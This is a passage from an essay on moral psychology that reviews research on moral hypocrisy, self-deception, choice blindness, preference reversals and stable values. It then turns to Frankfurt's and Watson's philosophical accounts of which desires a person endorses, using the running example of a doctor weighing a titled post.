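Batson, Thompson and colleagues asked in *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999) how people could flip a coin to assign tasks, favour themselves anyway, and still seem moral to themselves. They might misperceive what they did, for example by deciding after the toss that heads had meant "me". Or they might avoid comparing what they did with their moral standards. The experiments gave more support to avoidance. People still favoured themselves when the sides of the coin were labelled, which made the result hard to misread. Those who flipped in front of a mirror were fair, with 50% taking the better task, compared with about 85% of those who flipped without facing one.

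Participants who flipped the coin and then took the better task rated their decision as more moral, and felt less guilty, than participants who took it without flipping. In a follow-up also called *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for the explanation that people who had honestly won the toss raised the average rating, or for the idea that people ignored the toss because social standards weren't prominent enough in their minds.

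Nine out of ten is a result from a small sample, so the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Batson's later experiments repeatedly found proportions of 85% to 90%, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but they came from the same research group. People lied surprisingly little in the much larger body of die-rolling studies, so we should be cautious about saying how common Batson's kind of cheating is.

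Related experiments have not replicated well. Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that people cheated less after recalling the Ten Commandments than after recalling books they had read. They argued that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves. In the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, many laboratories followed the same procedure and found practically no effect of the reminder. This weakens the general idea that drawing attention to a moral standard makes people follow it, though it doesn't refute Batson's result, since Batson used a mirror rather than the commandments.

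In 2007 Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno reported that people forgave selfish behaviour more readily in members of their own group. A second replication, the *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, tested about 600 Americans with arbitrary groups and another 600 with political ones, and did not reproduce the original pattern.

Even if Batson's findings are sound, they don't show that people care only about appearing moral. *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (2015) disputes that reading, arguing that people may not accept in everyday life the principle the experimenters presented as moral. Few passengers toss a coin with a stranger before taking the last seat on a train, and few feel guilty for not doing so. Participants may have chosen to toss the coin because the experimenters called it fair, then realized they had never really thought they owed a stranger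 an equal chance.

It is also hard to find a hidden standard in these experiments. The participants wanted the better task, but nobody suggests that they thought more of themselves for getting it. The only standard in evidence is fairness, which they professed openly. Half of them flipped the coin to be fair, but most of those who lost ignored the result. Their public standard had little force against self-interest, but that doesn't mean that people secretly judge themselves by self-interest.

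### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, even though a false picture of oneself can lead to bad decisions. He developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in a 2011 paper. Liars have to keep both the truth and the lie in mind, and the strain may show, while people who believe what they are saying avoid that strain. Others may also forgive a false statement more easily if the speaker believed it.

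Van der Weele and Schwardmann describe the best test of this theory in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had done well on the test. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates.

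Two of every four people are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. Those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%, against 57.8% for those who knew nothing about the interviews. The difference was barely statistically significant, and its significance depended on one unusually pessimistic participant. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

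The researchers then tested whether confidence improved candidates' ratings. Before the interviews, each candidate saw a ball whose colour indicated, correctly three times out of four, whether they were in the top two, so luck made some candidates more confident and others less. The employers could not see the ball, but they gave higher ratings to candidates who had received good news. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate of the candidate's chances by about 0.32 points.

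Expecting to persuade someone had raised confidence by 4 to 6 points. An increase of that size would improve a candidate's rating by only 1 or 2 points. In some sessions the employers also took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, after which candidates' confidence no longer seemed to help them. The random feedback went wrong in those sessions, so the result is hard to interpret.

Other studies have found a similar effect on beliefs. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance more and looked for information in ways likely to bring them good news. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign each debater a side. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their side and became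 more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after debaters had heard opposing arguments for an hour and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

The debaters may have convinced themselves without self-deception, by learning more arguments for their side as they prepared. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They paid some people to write persuasive messages about a social issue and others to summarise the arguments for one side. If people deceive themselves in order to persuade, the persuaders should change their beliefs more than the summarisers. The resulting paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025), concludes that people can persuade themselves without deceiving themselves.

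That objection applies less to the Munich experiment, because candidates stated their confidence right after hearing about the interviews and had no arguments to read. They could still have spent a minute thinking of reasons they had done well.

Other critics doubt that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others. People are poor at detecting lies, so a liar may not need to believe the lie. Someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true could also make it calmly while keeping an accurate picture of the world. And self-deceivers sometimes fool only themselves. Neil Van Leeuwen argues that self-deception is a by-product of how the mind works in general, and that natural selection did not favour it for its own sake. The psychologist Hugo Mercier objects to the word "self-deception", saying in Scientific American's *Living a Lie* that no part of a person is deliberately fooling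 another part.

Von Hippel and Trivers propose that people unconsciously retain the truth they have hidden from themselves. This part of the theory matters most for a hidden standard, but it has the least support. The Munich researchers measured how confident people were but did not look for a more accurate estimate held unconsciously. Eric Funkhouser also points out that if the truth remained in the mind, it could produce the same telltale signs that self-deception was supposed to remove, so a person who was simply wrong would be more convincing.

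### Hidden motives in everyday life

Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson extend Trivers's idea to much of ordinary life in their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain*. They argue that people pursue status, allies and mates while sincerely giving nobler reasons, because others would object to the real ones. They compare how people behave with how people would behave if their stated reason were the main one.

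Education is one of their examples. Students care a great deal about graduating, even though they could learn much the same things without a degree, and employers pay far more for the final year that completes a degree than for the years before it. Simler and Hanson infer that students go to college largely to show employers that they are intelligent and hardworking, rather than mainly to learn.

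This is a good argument about what degrees are for, but it reveals little self-deception. Many students will cheerfully say that they enrolled to get a job, so their motive, though not noble, isn't hidden.

Simler and Hanson's account of medicine depends more on hidden motives. They suggest that medicine is partly a way of showing that we care about one another, like bringing food to a sick friend. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s, randomly assigned American families to different insurance plans. People with free care used considerably more of it than people who paid part of the cost. On average they were not noticeably healthier, although some poorer patients with high blood pressure did benefit.

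Patients may also use treatments that don't help because they can't tell which ones will. A frightened man who agrees to an unnecessary scan may want only to get well. The scan is an inefficient way to improve his health, but a mistaken belief explains his choice just as well as a hidden motive does. To favour the hidden motive, we would need evidence that he still wanted the scan after learning it was useless, or that he lost interest when nobody would know about it.

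Charity provides a partial test because researchers can vary who is watching. If people gave mainly to be seen giving, an audience should make a large difference. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson found a small average effect, which suggests that reputation is one reason people give, but not that it is usually the main one. Simler and Hanson could reply that people guard their reputations out of habit even when alone, or that they need to convince themselves too, but if public and private giving both count as evidence of a concern for reputation, neither can test whether that concern exists.

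The book is most persuasive as a source of suspicions to investigate. It is right that a sincere explanation can be wrong and that people have reasons to prefer flattering ones. But its claim about everyday life as a whole is much stronger than the evidence that any particular person has a hidden motive.

### When a function is evidence of a standard

Part of the difficulty is that "what generosity is for" can mean several things. Generosity's evolutionary function is the effect that made it spread among our ancestors, perhaps winning allies. A donor's motive is what moves her to give now, such as wanting a child to have enough to eat. Her standard is what she judges herself by. Parental love probably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but a father who sits up all night with a sick child isn't thinking about his genes. Nor would he think less of himself if he learned that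 the child was adopted.

The doctor's admiration for titles could have a similar history. If high-ranking people left more descendants, natural selection may have favoured an interest in rank. Almost everyone would then have inherited some of that interest, including people who judge themselves entirely by how they treat their patients. We therefore cannot use the evolved function of that interest to determine which standard a particular doctor uses.

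The supposed function of a hidden standard can still suggest where to look for it, especially in situations where that function and the professed reason would lead to different choices. Suppose the doctor says, even on an anonymous form, that she wants the titled post for its research budget. The next year the hospital moves the budget to the ward post. If she meant what she said, she should now ask for the ward post. Suppose she instead asks for the titled post again because its office is quieter, and the year after that because the ward has a difficult manager. She is then giving a new reason each year for the same choice.

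One such choice would prove little, since the office may really be quieter. Repeated choices like it would be good evidence that she is choosing by title and has a motive not to recognise this, especially if she also avoided anything that might show her the pattern, as Ellen avoided her teacher's email. Even then, her choices could come from an inherited taste for rank that plays no part in how she judges herself.

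To find out whether a researcher judges people by a title, someone would have to see how she responds when she gets everything else she says she wants. Suppose she has the budget, the quiet office and an easy manager, and nobody else knows that the committee considered her for the title and chose someone else. If she feels that she has failed, and privately ranks her untitled colleagues below the titled ones, she is measuring people by a standard she denies. If she is disappointed for a day and then gets on with her research, she probably wanted the title without judging anyone by it.

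## The case that no settled standard lies beneath

Suppose the committee turns the doctor down for the title, and she feels like a failure that evening but not the next morning. Some psychologists would say that neither feeling was the real one, because she has no stored judgment about titles to conceal, override or deny. In their view, she forms one when a meeting, a ballot paper or a disappointment prompts her to, and then mistakes it for something she has always thought.

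### Reasons that people work out afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by inspected four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected them when the interviewers suggested it.

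People make the same mistake about more serious matters. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people overhear someone apparently having a seizure, the less likely each is to help. However the researchers asked, participants persistently denied that the presence of others had influenced them. They had a motive to deceive themselves, since the truth was unflattering. But self-deception can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same mistake about stockings, where their self-respect isn't at stake.

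Nisbett and Wilson argue that people don't observe the mental processes behind their behaviour, but explain it using general ideas about what causes what, which an outsider could apply just as well. In one study, students read a harrowing scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to how moved they were, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the effect. Students who read the scene without the passage made similar predictions about its effect. People can still explain themselves correctly when the real cause happens to be the obvious one.

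All this concerns the causes of a judgment. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own evaluations and plans better than an observer does, so the doctor could be right that she admires titles even if she is wrong about why.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory (1965) extends the doubt to attitudes. According to *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory* (Sivacek, 1978), Bem proposed that people have no direct knowledge of their inner states and infer them from what they do and the conditions in which they do it. EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)* gives the example of someone who tries pistachio ice cream with no outside encouragement and concludes from how much she eats that she likes it. According to the same entry, people do this when their internal cues are unclear. The doctor might likewise notice that she asked for the titled post when nobody would find out, and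 conclude that she must care about titles. In that case, she would have formed this opinion partly by filling in the ballot, even though the ballot seemed to reveal an opinion she already held.

People may not notice when they acquire an opinion this way. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell in which participants wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write changed their opinions to fit the essays. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions, while a control group accurately remembered its earlier ones. The doctor's sense that she has always felt this way about titles could be mistaken too.

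### Defending an answer one never gave

Nisbett and Wilson could usually show that a group's explanations were wrong, but not which individuals were mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, solved this problem with sleight of hand. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but for three pairs secretly gave them the rejected photograph instead.

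Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the detection rate to no more than 26%. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Participants explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others seemed to remember their real choice, such as those who praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn.

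Moral principles are much closer to being standards than a passing preference between strangers' faces is. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half the participants rated general principles and half current controversies. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed altered statements beneath, so two of their ratings now appeared beside the opposite claim. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

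The researchers asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them. Participants accepted just over half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three judges who did not know the original ratings assessed the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing a reversal. People noticed more often when they had rated the statement near either end of the scale, but even at the very ends they missed 31% of reversals.

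Hall and colleagues considered dismissing the original answers as not reflecting real attitudes, but that would mean about half of their participants had no real attitude to some of the most visible moral issues in Sweden. They also considered blaming the survey, but the participants had defended the reversed answers convincingly.

### Whether the new opinion lasts

If people accepted the reversed answers only to avoid an awkward conversation, they should soon have returned to their original opinions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked participants about the same political issues again a few minutes later and then after a week. Participants accepted about half of the reversals in both the first experiment (140 people) and the second (232 people). The table gives the share of later answers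 on the opposite side of the scale from the original, with the first experiment's figure listed first.

| Original answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, and participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Reversed, and participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Left alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The top row exaggerates the effect of the trick, because people tended to accept reversals of opinions they were less sure of. It is fairer to compare all the reversed answers with the ones left alone, since the researchers chose at random which to reverse. On a 100-point scale, reversal moved opinions by about 12 or 13 points within minutes, and after a week the difference was still about 5 to 7 points. So the trick changed some opinions, but most of the average effect wore off in the first experiment and much of it in the second.

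Participants who accepted a reversed answer shifted their opinions about 10 points further soon afterwards if they had to give reasons for it instead of merely acknowledging it. Those who gave reasons had apparently persuaded themselves with arguments they had just made up.

Yet the answers that nobody had altered changed little on average over a week, so if people form their political opinions anew each time someone asks, they usually arrive at the same ones.

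Some commitments also survive when people's answers are secretly altered. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues reversed answers to an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, and participants missed 55% of the reversals. The researchers then told participants that an algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. Only 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier Swedish study had found that such feedback did change voting intentions. Participants in Argentina also felt less confident about reversed answers than about unaltered ones, even when they didn't ask to change the reversed answers.

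### Noticing without saying so

The most serious challenge to choice blindness is that people may notice the switch but say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, gave 64 people a computer version of the task with eight switches. Afterwards, participants could pick out about two-thirds of the switches they had not reported. In the first of the two experiments, ten people had reported no switches, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils also widened at switches they did not report.

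The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the pictures. Participants later identified 83% of unreported switches between colour photographs but only 29% of those between black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment. Grassi and colleagues also acknowledge that their results may not fully apply when an experimenter uses a magic trick. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that the method matters, since participants corrected only 12% of reversals produced by a magic trick on paper but 41% in another version of the experiment, where a malfunction was easier to imagine. A person who knows that paper doesn't change its text may infer that the answers are her own, much as Bem would expect.

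Silent noticing could explain why people don't complain, but it explains less well why their opinions were still different a week later, unless they noticed the switch and then changed their minds. It bears on the question of stored standards because people can notice a wrong answer only if they have kept something to compare it with. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found that most participants could reproduce their original rating after seeing a false one, and that those who had missed the change did this as well as those who had detected it. Participants may have remembered only the rating, or they may have made the same judgment again. Either way, accepting a false answer does not show that the original one is lost.

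### A preference that depends on the question

Even without any trickery, two ordinary questions can draw opposite preferences from the same person. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
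| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

A student who would sell the safe bet for $4 and the long shot for $5 seems to value the long shot more, even though she chose the safe bet. A likely explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the $16 prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but found the same reversals when they used real money.

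The students could have had a stored preference that one of the questions distorted, but there is no obvious reason to treat either the choice or the price as the accurate report. The doctor's colleagues face a similar problem. An open meeting may lead her to ask herself who deserves the titled post, while a ballot paper may lead her to ask which post she would enjoy. Her answers could differ without either being a truer account of what she values.

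One experiment illustrates how a person's judgments can be consistent with one another without expressing a prior view of what things are worth. In a 2003 paper, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described asking students whether they would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number for various goods, and then what the most they would pay was. Students with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered about $16. Yet nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Later studies have found much weaker effects of such arbitrary numbers.

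### A mind without hidden depths

The psychologist Nick Chater, who has worked with the choice-blindness researchers, goes further in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*, arguing that people have no hidden beliefs, motives or values to discover. In his account, the brain improvises thoughts and feelings one after another, so quickly that people mistake them for reports of what was already in their minds.

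Chater compares real people with Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. Readers can argue about why she throws herself under a train, but there is no fact about her inner life beyond what Tolstoy wrote. If a real Anna had survived and told her doctors why she did it, Chater thinks she too would have been interpreting her behaviour. Real people, however, go on to act in ways that can prove an interpretation wrong.

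Chater thinks that people improvise, but that each new thought builds on memories of earlier ones, much as judges follow precedents, which is why people have recognisable characters. This makes his theory more plausible but less radical. A doctor with thirty years of precedents for admiring titles would behave much like someone with a standard, and her memories would be as real and lasting as any stored evaluation. Chater denies only that there is a general principle behind them. Whether there is one may not matter for many purposes, including predicting what she will do at the next ballot.

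### The inner rational agent

Economists often judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, so it matters to them whether people have consistent preferences underneath. If preferences depend on how someone asks, the economist has to decide which ones count. A common answer is to correct for people's mistakes by estimating what they would choose if they paid attention and had full information and complete self-control, and to treat those choices as their true preferences.

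Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in their 2016 paper *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it assumes a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, which distorts the agent's coherent preferences when the person makes choices.

One of their examples comes from advocates of "nudging", who point out that the way a cafeteria displays its food affects what customers choose. Suppose a customer takes whichever comes first, cake or fruit. Infante and his colleagues imagine someone with the same feelings but unlimited attention, memory and reasoning ability, whom they call SuperReasoner. If seeing the cake first makes SuperReasoner want it more, he has made no error of logic or fact, so perfect reasoning does not determine what a person should want.

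If a customer with a nut allergy chooses a cake without knowing that it contains nuts, it is fair to say she wouldn't have wanted it had she known. Infante and his colleagues object to the further assumption that removing every such error would leave a complete and consistent set of preferences. Psychologists explain choices by processes such as attention, memory and emotion, and these explanations don't imply that there is a coherent agent beneath those processes.

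A well-meaning hospital manager could make this mistake about the doctor. He might let her sleep, give her all the facts about both posts and keep her colleagues out of sight, expecting her true preference to emerge. If she then wants the title when she thinks of her father and the ward when she thinks of her patients, he has no error left to correct. But the objection doesn't show that she lacks a settled preference. A customer who takes the fruit no matter where the cafeteria puts it has one, and whether people are like that customer is an empirical question.

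### Values that last for years

The best evidence of lasting structure comes from research on broad values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values, which he arranges in a circle so that neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict. He places prestige under power, and caring for the people around us under benevolence. These two values lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the doctor's dilemma is typical.

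Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years, and Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed a smaller group of young Italian adults for eight. In both studies, people who gave a value more weight than other participants did at the start generally still did so at the end, even though the average importance of some values changed. Political loyalties can last even longer. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades.

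Values also predict some conduct. In 2003, Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they behaved in ways that expressed them, as reported by the people themselves and, in some of the studies, by partners or peers. The link was strong for tradition and stimulation (the desire for novelty and excitement), moderate for power, and weak for benevolence and achievement. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social pressure weakens the link. If it leads nearly everyone to help a friend move house, helping reveals little about how much a particular person values kindness.

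These results are hard to explain if people invent their values from nothing whenever a researcher asks. Chater could reply that people follow the same precedents year after year, but precedents that last for years and guide behaviour are a kind of stored structure. A more serious limitation is that participants usually fill in the same questionnaire under similar conditions each time. The doctor might give one stable set of answers on a confidential form and a different, equally stable set in front of her colleagues.

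### Consistency within each setting

People can behave differently across settings but consistently within each one. In 1968, Walter Mischel pointed out that behaviour in one kind of situation is a rather poor predictor of behaviour in another. He and Yuichi Shoda later argued that the variation itself has a stable pattern. They described it with "if–then" rules, such as "if she is in situation A, she does X, but if she is in situation B, she does Y".

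Their best-known evidence comes from a summer camp for children with behavioural problems, which they studied with Jack Wright. Observers watched 84 children for an average of 167 hours each and recorded what they did in situations such as another child teasing them or an adult warning them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, with one lashing out mainly at other children and the other mainly at adults who corrected him. When the researchers compared each child's pattern across two sets of occasions, they found it moderately stable, especially for verbal aggression.

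If the doctor gives up the titled post at every open meeting and asks for it on every secret ballot, she too follows an if–then pattern. Someone who averaged her choices would conclude that she is indifferent to titles and miss what is most predictable about her. The pattern fits context-bound standards well, but a careful liar would show the same pattern.

In Mischel and Shoda's theory, each person has one stable network of beliefs, goals and feelings, not a separate self for every situation. Different situations activate different parts of this network. Both of the doctor's choices could therefore come from the same network, and neither would have to be the deeper one.

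### Predicting one's own reactions

People also know more about their automatic reactions than Nisbett and Wilson's work might suggest. In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked participants to predict their results on tests of implicit attitudes towards five social groups. The predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though the test results corresponded only weakly to the attitudes participants reported. Participants also predicted their own results better than they could have from beliefs about how people in general would respond.

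They might have noticed a slight warmth or unease as they thought about each group, or inferred their reactions from their past behaviour. The second explanation is close to Bem's theory, but it also depends on stored structure, because people can infer a disposition from past behaviour only if that behaviour has been fairly regular. The doctor could similarly learn to expect a moment of envy whenever a colleague receives a title.

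### How much is stored

The evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that people make up every evaluation from scratch. They keep broad priorities for years, and when a situation recurs, many of their reactions do too. But broad priorities often don't settle a particular case. The doctor could rank benevolence above power all her life and, until someone asked, have no opinion about whether a titled post with the same pay would be something to be proud of.

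Most people seem to have several standards, each tied to a context, rather than one that applies everywhere. Nearly everyone gives some weight to both kindness and status, and the setting can determine which one they judge themselves by. The doctor might judge herself by her patients' recovery when she is at work and by her rank when she is at a school reunion, and be sincere both times. A lasting order of priorities would explain why she usually judges herself by kindness, but her concern with rank at the reunion would still be sincere.

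Some people do hide a settled view, as some of the Berkeley voters apparently did, so people don't always construct their evaluations on the spot. But hidden standards don't explain every case either. The students who put a high price on one bet had chosen a different one, and neither the price nor the choice was better evidence of which bet they preferred.

People who have argued for a cause for years probably have more to draw on than people who first think about it when a stranger surveys them. The doctor has thought about titles since childhood, so she is unlikely to be improvising entirely. Her colleagues could learn more by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the boxes on the ballot. If her choice changes with the order, she probably had no settled preference between the posts. If she chooses the title every year whatever the order, she has a settled preference,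 at least when she votes in private.

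## Reflective endorsement as the test of what an agent values

If the doctor asks for the title on every secret ballot, her colleagues can learn that she privately wants it, but not whether she endorses wanting it. She might be pleased that she seeks titles, or she might dislike that about herself each time she fills in the form. Many philosophers think a person's evaluations are truly her own only if they have authority for her, but they disagree about where that authority comes from.

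### Three addicts

The modern debate began with Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*. In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a therapist who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them, but has no wish to take it. The therapist has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, which is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act.

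Frankfurt thinks that second-order volitions are essential to being a person, and he illustrates them with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always fails to resist it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with refraining, so he can say that a force other than his own makes him take it. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins, though he may be clever about getting the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. He could not have stopped, but Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely because he has made the desire his own.

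The doctor's ballot paper would look the same whether she wished that titles had no hold on her, ticked the box gladly and would worry if her ambition ever faded, or had never asked herself whether she wants to be ambitious.

Frankfurt did not require second-order volitions to rest on good reasons. He allowed that a person might form them capriciously, and said that they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

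### Wanting and valuing

Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that a desire's authority depends on whether it comes from a judgment that something is good. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a losing squash player who wants to smash his opponent in the face. Neither sees any value in the act, not even value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people do value what they want, but want it more strongly than they think it deserves.

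The same desire can have either source. The doctor might want the title because she thinks distinction in medicine is worth having, or because her parents taught her to feel pleased at the word "professor". Watson says someone brought up to think divorce wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage while seeing no reason to stay in it. He compares this guilt to hunger or anger, even though it sounds like a moral judgment, because it persists whatever the person now thinks. On this view, the man who left a strict church does not value the rule that still makes him feel guilty on Sundays.

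According to Watson, people's values are the principles and ends they would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values make up the standpoint from which they judge everything else. The moment has to be cool because a desire can temporarily affect a person's judgment. If the doctor thinks titles important only while she has a ballot paper in front of her, and regrets it for the rest of the year, she doesn't value them in Watson's sense.

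Sincerely claiming to hold a value is not enough to show that someone holds it. Watson says that if someone never felt inclined to act on a supposed value, this would count against the claim that they held it. A doctor who spoke movingly about her patients but never felt inclined to help one would not value their care, however calmly she said she did.

### What gives a higher desire its authority

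Watson also objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is only another desire. If the doctor wants the title and also wants not to act on that want, she has two competing desires, and calling one "higher" describes what it is about but gives it no authority. She might not care which one wins. If she needs a third-order desire to settle the matter, she will need a fourth to support the third, and so on.

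Frankfurt had expected this objection. He answered in 1971 that when people commit themselves decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson replied that this is merely an arbitrary refusal to continue the series.

According to *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016), Frankfurt later admitted that his wording had been obscure and compared the decision to checking a sum. If someone adds up a column of figures, gets the same total twice and has no reason to doubt it, she could go on checking forever, but stopping would be reasonable, not arbitrary.

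The comparison explains when it is reasonable to stop reflecting, but not why the higher desire should win. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that people whose desires conflict can change the higher one instead of the lower. The doctor could stop caring about titles, or she could decide there is nothing wrong with ambition. The second may well be easier, as it may have been for some of Batson's participants. It may also be wiser, since her disapproval of ambition could be mistaken.

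Watson's own theory handles the regress better. On his account, the doctor asks which post is more worth having, not which of her desires she would like to act on. She can question any of her values, but only by relying on others, so she never reaches a point where she has set them all aside and needs something further to endorse the whole set.

But people may have had no say in how they acquired their values. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* describes a state that conditions its citizens to like their lives. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson asks whether those citizens might satisfy Frankfurt's theory, and he acknowledges in a footnote that his own theory faces the same difficulty. If the doctor's teachers drilled modesty into her as thoroughly as her parents had drilled in admiration for titles, what she endorses in a cool moment might only reflect which training worked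 better.

Frankfurt later said that people take responsibility for a trait by accepting it now, however they acquired it. That is reasonable up to a point, because everyone's values come from somewhere. But it means that reflective endorsement cannot distinguish values that people would have reached by themselves from values that someone skilfully implanted.

### Satisfaction and wholeheartedness

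In 1992 Frankfurt tried to stop the regress with a new account of identification. As Peeters explains it, people identify with a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning that they have no tendency to change their condition. They need not form any belief or intention about it. Because satisfaction is only the absence of that tendency, it needs no further act of approval.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, describes accepting one's own desires, whether gladly or in weary resignation, as most people's normal condition. They are wholehearted when they also have no conflict between what they do, what they want and what they want to want.

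Some desires are too objectionable to accept, and Frankfurt says people treat these as outlaws. He imagines feeling, out of nowhere, a desire to kill his beloved son. The desire is real, but he does not want to kill his son, and the desire gives him no reason to, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. Frankfurt writes of anyone who has a desire, "What it gives him is a problem." The person must decide whether to accept the desire as a candidate for satisfaction or refuse it any standing.

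However, a person may be satisfied for the wrong reasons. Peeters cites the philosopher David Velleman's objection that people may stop resisting a desire because they are depressed. If the doctor were too exhausted to keep fighting her vanity, she might have no tendency to change, but it would be odd to say that exhaustion had made vanity one of her values. Frankfurt is willing to count weary resignation as acceptance, which makes such cases hard to exclude.

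Velleman's other objection concerns Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love and repressed the hatred. Velleman argued that trying to disown one of these emotions made him ill, and that Frankfurt recommends the same effort as a cure. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas a person can disown a desire while remaining aware of it.

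That reply fits poorly with Frankfurt's later lectures, which describe a "psychic immune response" that sets up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against unacceptable desires, perhaps without the person noticing. The doctor could then have outlawed her ambition without learning that she had any. She would feel wholehearted about her patients partly because she had not looked at the ambition that competed with them. Feeling wholehearted therefore cannot show that a person has no unacknowledged standard.

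It may not be a good ideal either. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being, and *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that Frankfurt's ideal turns inner conflict into a defect of character. A doctor who remains undecided between research and her patients may be right that both are worth a great deal.

### Policies that organise a life

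Michael Bratman wants to explain how people can own some desires and reject others without imagining a little person in the head who does the approving. He thinks Frankfurt was right to look for a higher-order attitude, but that a mere desire is the wrong kind. He also takes seriously what he calls the Platonic challenge, which comes from views like Watson's. If people's higher-order attitudes normally follow their judgments about what is good, those judgments, rather than the attitudes themselves, may give a desire its authority.

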